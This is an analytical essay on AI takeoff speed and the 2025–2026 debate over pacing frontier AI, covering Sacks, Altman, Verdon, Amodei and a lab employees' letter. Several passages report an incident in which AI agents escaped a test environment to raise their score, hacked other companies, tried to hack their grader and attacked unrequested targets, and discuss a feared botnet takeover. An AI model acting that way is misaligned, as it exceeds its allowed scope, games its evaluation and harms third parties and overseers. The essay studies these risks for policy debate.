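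There is some evidence that companies learn from failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI reports that its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after its response to the incident. That change came within about two months, faster than any legislature could have acted, though more safety work may not solve the problem. In September the heads of six AI companies also signed a White House accord that calls for external audits, well before the Illinois requirement begins. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding, so companies could adopt it quickly but nobody can enforce it.

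Releasing a model openly, so that anyone can run and modify it, may speed up correction further. Andreessen argued in 2023 that open-source AI should be free to spread. Once a model is open, thousands of outsiders can look for faults and build defences without waiting for the developer's permission. They can also try different solutions at the same time, which is the kind of variety that Jezos and bayeslord wanted to protect.

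### Where learning by use runs out

This is the best argument for expecting people to keep up with AI, and it is probably right about most everyday faults. But like Andreessen's plan to ban bad uses as they appear, it does little about a failure that is very large the first time it happens. It is also weaker for failures that harm people other than the developer and its customers, because competition gives a company less reason to prevent them. Open release also makes one kind of correction impossible, because a developer can fix the model on its own servers but can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

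The aviation example supports Barnett's argument less than he suggests. Airlines learned from experience, but government investigators also study crashes, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. That 21-month pause helped make the aircraft safer. The example still favours Barnett in one respect, since regulators grounded the plane only after it had failed in use.

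### What delay costs

Barnett also argues that delaying AI would cause deaths that AI-assisted medicine could have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die during those ten years.

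That estimate looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or somewhat more than 600 million in a decade, and AI would not prevent every death from its first day. But his conclusion about the two cases still holds. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, far fewer than 600 million.

The same figures can support a short delay. A one-year delay would lose at most about 60 million lives, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point, even without counting future generations. Barnett's position therefore depends mainly on his beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce that risk. Someone could accept all his reasoning about the value of medicine and still disagree with either belief.

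### If people adapt, how fast can AI go?

A reader of *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Barnett that people learn to adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. Someone who calls for acceleration presumably thinks AI is progressing too slowly, so the reader asked how fast it should progress.

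The weak point in Barnett's argument is the speed of change. The examples of planes and lifts show that people learn from use, but not that they can learn at any speed. Both improved over decades, and each generation stayed in use long enough for people to discover its faults. If a new model replaces the last one every few months, the experience people gain with one may no longer apply to the next.

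Another reader suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing down language models. A reply that appears to be Barnett's rejects this, arguing that general-purpose agents will do far more for health and wealth, and that what makes them useful also makes them risky. It does not specify how fast progress should be. Barnett could answer that nobody should choose a speed, since he favours a presumption of liberty. But developers and investors would then set the pace, and they have no particular reason to match it to how fast everyone else can adapt.

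The reply also contains an argument that weakens Barnett's case. It says that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they needed other industries, such as plants for liquefying helium, that did not yet exist. If new medicines likewise have to wait for factories, trials and clinics, AI that arrives a year earlier may bring cures forward by much less than a year, and delaying AI would then cause fewer deaths. Barnett could respond that general-purpose agents would build the factories faster too. That may be true, but it is harder to see how they would shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

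### A limit on adaptation

One argument from 2023 is that an economy can adjust to a new technology only so fast, because prices, job changes and investment take time. Students spend three to six years at university, and employees may change jobs only once every five to ten years. Its proponent therefore guessed that the economy would need five to ten years to adapt to ChatGPT as it was at the end of 2022. GPT-4 followed within months. The proponent claimed that releasing it so soon brought no extra economic benefit, because companies had not yet adjusted to the previous model, but added to the risk of unemployment, crime and worse.

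The proposed remedy was to cap growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs at 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, computing power would double only once between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audit requirement, and developers would not have trained a model the size of GPT-4 until 2029.

Critics found the claim about benefits too strong. A company that has never used AI can start with the newest version and skip the older ones, just as some developing countries adopted mobile phones without building landlines. A better model can also help some people immediately. One critic expected that a much more capable chatbot would change how programmers and writers worked within a month. Another feared that other countries would pull ahead if OpenAI held its models back.

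These objections are convincing against the idea that faster progress brings no benefit at all, but much weaker against the claim about harm. A programmer can start using a new model in an afternoon, but one who loses a job to it may need years to retrain. Losing 10% of jobs over ten years is also much easier to deal with than losing them in three months. People can benefit from AI faster than they can recover from the damage it does, so rapid adoption does not show that they are correcting its problems quickly.

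AI might raise the limit by doing some of the adapting. It could retrain workers, draft regulations and search for faults in other AIs faster than any human institution can. This would shorten the lag, but it could also hand over to AI the decisions that Kulveit and colleagues think people need to keep. An auditor who has an AI search a million records and then judges the findings is still doing the correcting. If the AI also decides which findings matter, because no person could read them in time, the auditor has little way of knowing whether the audit is accurate.

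## The claim that fast takeoff had been disproved, 2025

How quickly people can adapt matters much less if AI does not take off quickly. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks argued on X that events had already contradicted predictions of a rapid takeoff. He was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*), so his view could affect policy.

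"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote in the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints. He said they depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming all-knowing.

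The rest of Sacks's post was more careful than its opening sentence. He praised strong improvements in quality, usability and price, and called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing and none of them held all the power. He added that the race was dynamic, "so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

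Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed the post. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, "whether destructive or utopian". Cowen's version is more consistent, because evidence against a sudden catastrophe is often evidence against sudden abundance too.

### What clustering can show

Sacks was right that companies would not keep leapfrogging each other if a local takeoff had already happened. If one company had an AI that was improving itself by the day, and kept the results to itself, nobody would catch up. So the leapfrogging of 2025 shows that no company had reached that point by then. It is much weaker evidence about whether one would in 2027. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly ordinary until the end, so he and Sacks would both have predicted an ordinary August.

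Clustering and leapfrogging are mainly evidence about whether a takeoff would be local, not whether it would be fast. Suppose five companies' AIs all learn to do most AI research in the same quarter, and the companies copy one another well enough to stay within a few months of one another. The companies could keep clustering and leapfrogging while their AIs all went from human level to superintelligence within a year, and governments would have no more time to respond than if one company had done it alone.

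Specialization is even weaker evidence. A company trying to speed up AI research would want a model that is unusually good at coding. The fictional company in *AI 2027* begins its takeoff with a model that is good at many things but "great at helping with AI research".

Sacks also observed that AI models could not set their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. This seems a better reason to doubt that an explosion was under way in 2025, but a takeoff can begin while people still direct the work. In January 2027 of the scenario, human researchers each manage a team of AIs, and the company's algorithms are already improving at three times the normal pace.

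### What *AI 2027* expected of 2025

The most discussed fast-takeoff forecast at the time was *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025. August 2025 was too early to refute it, because its takeoff happens in 2027. The scenario describes the AI assistants of mid-2025 as "stumbling agents" that are impressive in chosen examples but expensive and unreliable. By early 2026, AI is making the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. During 2027, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

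The scenario has no company far ahead before then, either. In it, the other companies are three to nine months behind the leader, and in early 2026 several rivals release models that match or beat the leader's previous one. Sacks's description of the market roughly matches the scenario's for the same period.

The title *AI 2027* also overstates its authors' commitment to that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year.

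The most likely year in a forecast can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 15% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 50% later or never. 2027 is the most likely year and the median falls at the end of 2028, but there is an 80% chance that the explosion doesn't happen in 2027. If the forecaster had put only a 3% chance on it happening before August 2025, the fact that it hadn't happened by then would hardly change the forecast.

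AI 2027 said that the 2027 part of its story could plausibly run about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Five years would be a slow takeoff on the definition used here. Evidence against the 2027 story would have to be about its mechanism, such as a long period in which AI stopped getting more useful to AI researchers, which one model launch could not show.

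### How close the companies were

Sacks's description of the market was accurate and held up well over the following year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, counting to about June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks.

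This supports Hanson's old expectation that rivals would copy one another, and is evidence against the idea that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. The count overstates the rivalry a little, because OpenAI sometimes overtook its own models. GPT-5 Pro scored only half a point more than GPT-5, well within the index's margin of error. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories since GPT-4.

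The index also shows roughly how tightly the models were clustered when Sacks wrote. The last column below converts each gap into time, using Epoch AI's finding that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Model | Company | Score | Points behind GPT-5 | Approximate time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.1 | 2.9 | 2½ months |
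| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 146.2 | 3.8 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 144.3 | 5.7 | 5 months |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the times are approximate. They range from two and a half to five months, somewhat shorter than the three to nine months *AI 2027* assumed.

The best score among models without the "reasoning" step that o1 introduced rose by 6 points a year. The best score overall rose more than twice as fast while the lead was changing hands every seven weeks. Fierce competition coincided with faster progress, which is a good reason not to treat competition as evidence against it.

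Faster progress could also end the clustering of scores. At 14 points a year, a company five months behind the leader trails by about 6 points. If a takeoff raised the pace to 14 points a month, the same five months would leave it 70 points behind, more than the 52 points the best score has gained since GPT-4, according to Globaia. The leader could then have abilities that nobody else could match. Leaks and copying might shorten the delay, but they would have to shorten it a great deal to keep the scores close. The close scores of 2025 therefore depended partly on the pace of progress.

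### From five companies to two

Sacks did not name his five companies, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which ones he meant. A year later, the field looked narrower to some observers. In September 2026, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated frontier progress and that others would find it hard to catch up, citing revenue, benchmark scores and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question.

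That is one writer's judgement, and a lead shared by two companies does not show that Yudkowsky was right about a local takeoff. But Sacks's reassurance rested partly on his view that several strong private companies made it harder for a single company and the state to control AI together, and two companies offer less protection against that than five. Axios's caution from 2025 applies whether two companies lead or five, since a company that does not yet exist may overtake them, as Google overtook the early leaders in internet search.

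### The retreat from "AGI soon"

Sacks dismissed predictions of mass job losses as "as overhyped as AGI itself". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes other prominent people growing less enthusiastic about AGI that summer. Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". In April, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted AGI within three to five years. By August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

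Altman was objecting to the term AGI and Schmidt to the industry's focus, but neither had withdrawn a forecast. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspected that Altman wanted to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. Tegmark was guessing at Altman's motive, but he was right that a company can stop using the term without changing its plans.

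Sriram Krishnan, a White House official who worked on AI policy, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi (2025) replied that this depends on what "imminent" means. He considered GPT-5 reasonable evidence against AGI arriving within six months or a year, but argued that one disappointing model could not rule it out within several years. He worried that officials would establish the narrower claim and then make policy as if AGI were decades away. He compared this to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing, and concluding in 1911 that the danger had passed.

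It is also doubtful that GPT-5 showed a slowdown. OpenAI had released only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already seen most of the improvement. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains in both generations. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5*, thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 3 points more than o3, which had come out nearly four months earlier, compared with the gain of about 4 expected from the trend. It scored 13 points more than o1-mini, released 11 months earlier in September 2024, which matches the trend almost exactly.

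Some people who doubted AGI did not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's post, was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, because they seemed to have no real understanding. Ruthenis still thought they might automate AI research and set off a process ending in human extinction, and gave roughly a 20% chance to a range of outcomes that included this and less drastic transformations. So even if Krishnan is right that today's methods will not lead to AGI, people might still need to prepare for a fast takeoff.

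Some in the industry still expected rapid progress. At the end of August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still thought companies could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026, though Zvi said he would be very surprised if it happened that fast. Jason Calacanis, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, predicted that robots would replace every Amazon factory worker and driver before 2030, then changed the date to 2035 after someone offered to bet against him. Zvi argued that meeting even the later date would require something like AGI, and wondered whether Sacks and Krishnan would call that prediction disproved as well.

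### What a longer timeline gives up

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said he expected AGI to take about another decade, an assessment of progress that Roytburg (2025) calls sobering. Sacks joined Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz for a conversation that their firm, a16z, posted in early November as *David Sacks* (2025). The show notes list under three minutes on "When AGI?" and then more than six on "Polytheistic AI", a phrase that suggests many AIs rather than a single godlike one. Sacks had made the same point about locality in August.

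Giving up the belief that AGI is near resolves the tension between welcoming it and expecting time to adapt. If AGI is thirty years away, legislators can take two years over a law and revise it many times. But a later arrival also postpones much of what made acceleration attractive. If the medicines that only AGI could discover arrive in 2045 instead of 2030, about 900 million people will die in the meantime (at the current rate of 60 million a year), including many who hoped AGI would cure them.

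A longer timeline also weakens the case against slowing AI development, because a six-month safety review takes up much less of a thirty-year race than of a three-year one. Sacks could answer that existing AI is already very valuable, and that the United States should want to lead in it whether or not AGI is near. That is a reasonable case for ordinary technology policy, but it gives less reason to treat every delay as an emergency.

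A longer timeline is also a financial problem for the AI industry. The newsletter Newcomer wrote that it would probably be good for workers if any mass job losses came incrementally, but that the economics of generative AI rested on "a promise of imminent transformational change". Investors who put in money expecting a transformation within five years may not be willing to wait twenty.

A long timeline does not rule out a fast takeoff, either. If Altman's argument about unused hardware is right, it makes one more likely.

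Andreessen expected slower change without moving the date of AGI. In April 2026 he argued that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, given "the messy reality of 8 billion people," according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). This is plausible for hospitals and schools, which have to reorganize before they can make much use of AI. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal with a new hacking tool does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

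### Altman keeps both beliefs

Two months before Sacks's post, Altman (2025) had published *The Gentle Singularity*, which kept both the short timeline and the promise of time to adapt. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and thought humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

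Altman described two feedback loops that could make progress much faster. Scientists were already using AI to do AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Robots might also one day mine the materials and run the factories needed to make more robots and data centres. He considered the possibility that researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Even so, he expected the experience to feel "impressive but manageable", because people quickly adapt to almost anything.

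His main image is of an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponential growth at any speed. Over five years, capability that doubles every ten years grows by about 40%, while capability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. Both curves are smooth, and both look the same from every point if the scale is adjusted, so the image cannot show that the change will be manageable.

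Altman's own examples suggest that institutions might not adapt in time. Suppose an institution needs two years to respond to a problem. If researchers do a decade's work each year, they will complete twenty years' worth of research at today's pace before the institution responds. If they do a decade's work each month, they will complete 240 years' worth. Altman offered these rates as possibilities, not forecasts, but he did expect progress to keep accelerating, and his essay does not explain why people's ability to adapt would accelerate with it. His historical example, the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, took generations.

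Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, by which he meant being able to guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want in the long term. Only then would companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and society would learn from its mistakes. That order is sensible, and more demanding than fixing each problem as it appears. But Altman believed that the takeoff had already begun, and the essay does not propose slowing it if alignment takes longer than expected. In *Thanks For the Memos*, Zvi objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

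*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is more sympathetic to the gentle part, since earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. It doubts the short timeline, finding signs of it in executives' statements and in investment but not in broad economic data or in how quickly businesses were adopting AI. But economic data and adoption rates measure how far AI has spread through the economy, and they could stay low while AI improved rapidly inside the laboratories.

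Altman's colleague Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, also combined the two beliefs. In an August 2026 conversation with Theo Jaffee, he suggested that society might already have entered an era of AGI without fully noticing, and the two discussed why the biggest changes might still come gradually (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). Achiam's view is easier to defend if the bar for AGI is low. Altman was writing about superintelligence, which leaves much less room for slow change afterwards.

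## Opposition to pacing AI development, July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for ways to limit how fast AI improves. Accelerationists objected for several reasons, only some of which depend on takeoff being slow.

### The speed Verdon expected

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, explained his views in Steve Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast episode from about the start of July. Hsu, a physicist who shares much of Verdon's outlook, recorded it in Berkeley for a documentary about AI. Verdon described AI as an exponential technology that "can improve itself further" and improve people too. He hoped it would lengthen lives, solve nuclear fusion and supply the engineering needed to settle Mars.

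He did not expect self-improvement to be explosive. Later in Hsu's episode, he said that people who feared AI had thought a human-level system would improve itself overnight because they did not understand optimization or the thermodynamic limits to computation. He thought power would be the obstacle in practice. Companies can build only so many nuclear reactors to run their chips, so progress might follow an S-curve and level off until new kinds of computer started another cycle.

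The e/acc notes of 2022 had left this question open. Verdon's answer is still imprecise because he did not say how long the steep part of the curve would last or how capable AI would be when it flattened. Ruling out an overnight explosion is compatible with Davidson's one to twelve months and with the two-year foom that Yudkowsky said would support his argument equally well.

A power shortage limits how many chips can run, which is a good reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't limit how much software can improve at using those chips. Verdon's own company, Extropic, is trying to remove the limit with hardware that he hopes will deliver 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, AI supercomputers would take about ten years to gain 10,000 times as much computing power. If Extropic succeeded much sooner, and its machines could run the best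 AI systems, one of Verdon's main reasons for doubting a fast takeoff would disappear.

Some of his other claims seem to require faster progress than a plateau would allow. He said Anthropic was obsessed with building a singleton, a single AI with decisive power over all others, and seemed to be "on the edge of creating it". He also thought the greatest danger was "a huge gap in capabilities" between one company or country and the rest, because the leader could predict the others well enough to control them. To open such a gap by technical means, Anthropic would need an AI that improved faster than rivals could copy it, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a local takeoff.

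But a singleton could also come from politics. When Hsu asked for a nightmare scenario for roughly the next ten years, Verdon described a world government that takes over the top laboratories, persuades people that they cannot be trusted with AI, and uses its own AI to manufacture their consent. That could happen without any takeoff. Verdon moved between the technical danger and the political one, but his forecast of slow progress is consistent only with the political danger.

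Verdon also said that nobody has the power to stop progress, but credited e/acc with saving it from over-regulation ("we won, right? At least for now"). The two remarks are consistent if he meant that any one country can hold itself back but nobody can stop AI everywhere. When another interviewer asked about a pause agreed between the United States and China, Verdon predicted that both would secretly break it because there was too much to gain. This is a serious objection to a complete halt. It is weaker against a limit on speed, because each side would gain less by cheating, though cheating might also be harder to detect.

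### AGI as a coordinate singularity

Verdon told Hsu that AGI is a "coordinate singularity", a term from the physics of black holes. A black hole's horizon is the surface from inside which nothing can escape, not even light. For a black hole that does not rotate, with a horizon of radius *r*ₛ, the oldest formula for measuring intervals in space and time is

d*s*² = −(1 − *r*ₛ/*r*)*c*²d*t*² + d*r*²/(1 − *r*ₛ/*r*) + *r*²dΩ²

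where *r* marks the distance from the centre, *t* is time as a distant observer measures it, *c* is the speed of light and dΩ stands for a small change of angle. At the horizon *r* equals *r*ₛ, so the second term divides by zero. The infinity comes from the choice of coordinates, much as lines of longitude run together at the North Pole although the ice there is perfectly ordinary. Physicists can choose other coordinates that work smoothly across the horizon. A standard measure of curvature, 12*r*ₛ²/*r*⁶, is finite there and becomes infinite only at the centre.

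To someone hovering outside a black hole, a falling traveller appears to slow down and fade without ever crossing the horizon. The traveller crosses in a finite time by her own watch, and she notices nothing special if the black hole is large.

Verdon compares the usual view of intelligence to a map drawn along human dimensions, on which the point where AI matches people looks like the edge. On a better map, that point would be one among many, followed by systems that master the physical skills robots need, then biology, then matter at the quantum level. The comparison is a useful warning against treating AGI as a single dramatic date. It is also consistent with the observation that people can set the bar for AGI high or low without changing the AI.

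The comparison is a strange choice for reassurance, though. The traveller passes smoothly through the horizon, cannot detect the crossing by any measurement she makes on the spot, and can never come back. Every path from there leads to a real singularity at the centre, which Verdon mentioned but set aside as "a different story".

She also can't tell from the smoothness how long she has left. If she has fallen freely from far away, the time from the horizon to the centre is 2*r*ₛ/3*c*.

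| Mass of the black hole | Radius of the horizon | Time from horizon to centre |
|---|---|---|
| One Sun | 3 km | 7 microseconds |
| 4.3 million Suns | 13 million km | 28 seconds |
| 6.5 billion Suns | 19 billion km | 12 hours |

The horizon is a coordinate singularity in every row, although near the smallest of these black holes, gravity would pull a person apart before she reached it. If AGI is similar, a smooth passage leaves open how fast AI will improve afterwards and whether people can undo what they have done.

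The transition to AI need not be as irreversible as falling into a black hole. For example, a government can repeal a law that lets machines make certain decisions. Verdon favours open release because it spreads power, but it also makes the transition harder to reverse, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies. He may be right that spreading power is worth this loss of reversibility.

### The letter of July 28

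Verdon spoke before the Hugging Face break-in changed the debate over pacing AI. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked environment to raise their test score, and had also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

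A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories acknowledge that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but warn of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed for deliberate pacing.

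The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi considers this the letter's cleverest feature, along with its choice of "pacing" over "pause" and its omission of the worst outcomes. People who disagree about how large or near the danger is could all sign. Zvi complains that many opponents ignore the difference between preparing to slow AI and slowing it. But he claims more than the letter supports when he takes it as evidence that many employees are terrified. Signing shows that they think an option to slow down is worth having, and some may have signed mainly as a precaution.

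An accelerationist can object to having the option to slow AI at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society will need to slow AI, and that having the tools ready would then avoid a loss of 100 units. Preparation is worth 10 units on average. Suppose also that a government with those tools has a 30% chance of using them needlessly, which would cause a loss of 20 units. The average loss from needless use is 6 units, so preparation is still worthwhile. If the chance of needless use is 60%, the average loss is 12 units, and preparation does more harm than good. Verdon would probably expect a figure closer to 60%, since he thinks centralized power attracts the people most likely to abuse it. His objection does not depend on takeoff being slow.

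The Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favours faster technological progress, took a more moderate position. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan divide the letter's implicit argument into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down would be a good way to reduce the risk. They stress that slowing AI could delay cures and abundant robotic labour, but still recommend preparing now through measures that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

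### Amodei asks companies to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing in September that companies should start improving their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that at Hugging Face a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

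Verdon had said that fearful people wrongly imagined AI as a greedy, self-protective human, when current systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He may be right about that lack of interest, but the agents at Hugging Face did damage without putting their own survival first.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

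1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

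A second essay, which Zvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds principles for legislation.

Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Altman used a similar premise in 2023 to argue for starting early. If people learn mainly from the newest systems, it makes sense to reach informative systems soon and then spend longer on them.

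He also said that pacing would not halt technical progress, which would "still seem fast". If AI would reach a critical level in one year at its present speed, companies would have to slow to half that speed to gain an extra year, and to a third to gain two. If AI's help with research had recently doubled the speed of progress, as METR later estimated it nearly had for some of Anthropic's work, halving the speed would return progress to roughly its earlier rate, which few accelerationists had considered too slow to celebrate.

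Pacing would also slow medical progress, because Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. But researchers could keep using existing models, so delaying frontier models by a year would probably delay cures by less than a year.

### Sacks tells the companies to go ahead

David Sacks replied on X within about a day. In the post, quoted in The Tribune, he told the companies that they did not need new regulations to slow down, because they set the frontier. He said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that after Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to give up some power in exchange for reliability. If they refused to slow down voluntarily, he would take their appeal as "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies.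 *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents the reply as a challenge to the idea that AI companies need Washington's permission.

Sacks was blunter in a CBS News interview the next day. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He thought Amodei should either explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead the company.

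These arguments do not depend on AI improving slowly. Sacks was arguing about who should decide, and he was right that a company that believes its model is dangerous can withhold it without a law requiring it to. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A longer slowdown is harder for one company to sustain, because its rivals may not join in. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players face one of four situations, depending on the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and other factors. In one, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. This situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the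 companies' position.

| Company A | Company B | Value to A in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to A if trust is the only obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whatever company B does, and B reasons the same way, so each ends up with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3. Proof that B has slowed down does not help, because A would still gain by racing. If trust is the only obstacle, however, A wants to do whatever B does, so evaluators who could verify that B had slowed down would be enough to let both companies slow down voluntarily.

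Sacks's advice could work in the second case, especially with Amodei's first step, but it would fail in the first unless something changed the values. Liability might change them, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has less to gain from racing. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a delay that removed the risk, even though the delay would spare society $5 billion in expected damage. Liability therefore works badly for smaller developers and for any disaster too large for courts to compensate the victims. It works better for companies as large as Anthropic, whose stock-market listing was expected to value it at over $2 trillion.

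### The queue, the cartel and China

In August, Sacks had already attacked a different proposal, for a regulator that would test AI models before release. He said it would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues, and would "slow us down horribly". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), a partisan account, reprints the remarks.

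Whether he is right depends on the regulator's capacity. If it can test models as quickly as companies submit them, a three-month test delays each release by three months but doesn't reduce the number of releases each year. If companies submit 20 models a year and the regulator can test only 12, the queue will be eight months long after one year and sixteen months long after two. This would slow releases a great deal but do little about the dangers that worried Amodei most. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and a company can use an AI to help build its successor without ever releasing it to the public. Evaluators embedded in the company could observe both.

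Critics also suspected the companies' motives. In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that pacing would benefit Anthropic at the expense of smaller rivals, who cannot afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also pointed to personal and financial links between Anthropic and the people who fund or carry out evaluations. These links are a good reason to have evaluators whom Anthropic does not choose or pay. The cartel charge also has some force, because competition law exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to limit their progress, and Amodei's plan includes an exemption from that law.

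But a limit on only the most advanced developers would let smaller ones catch up, so the outcome depends on whether the rules apply to everyone. Either way, Amodei's motives are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, because a company can profit from a true warning.

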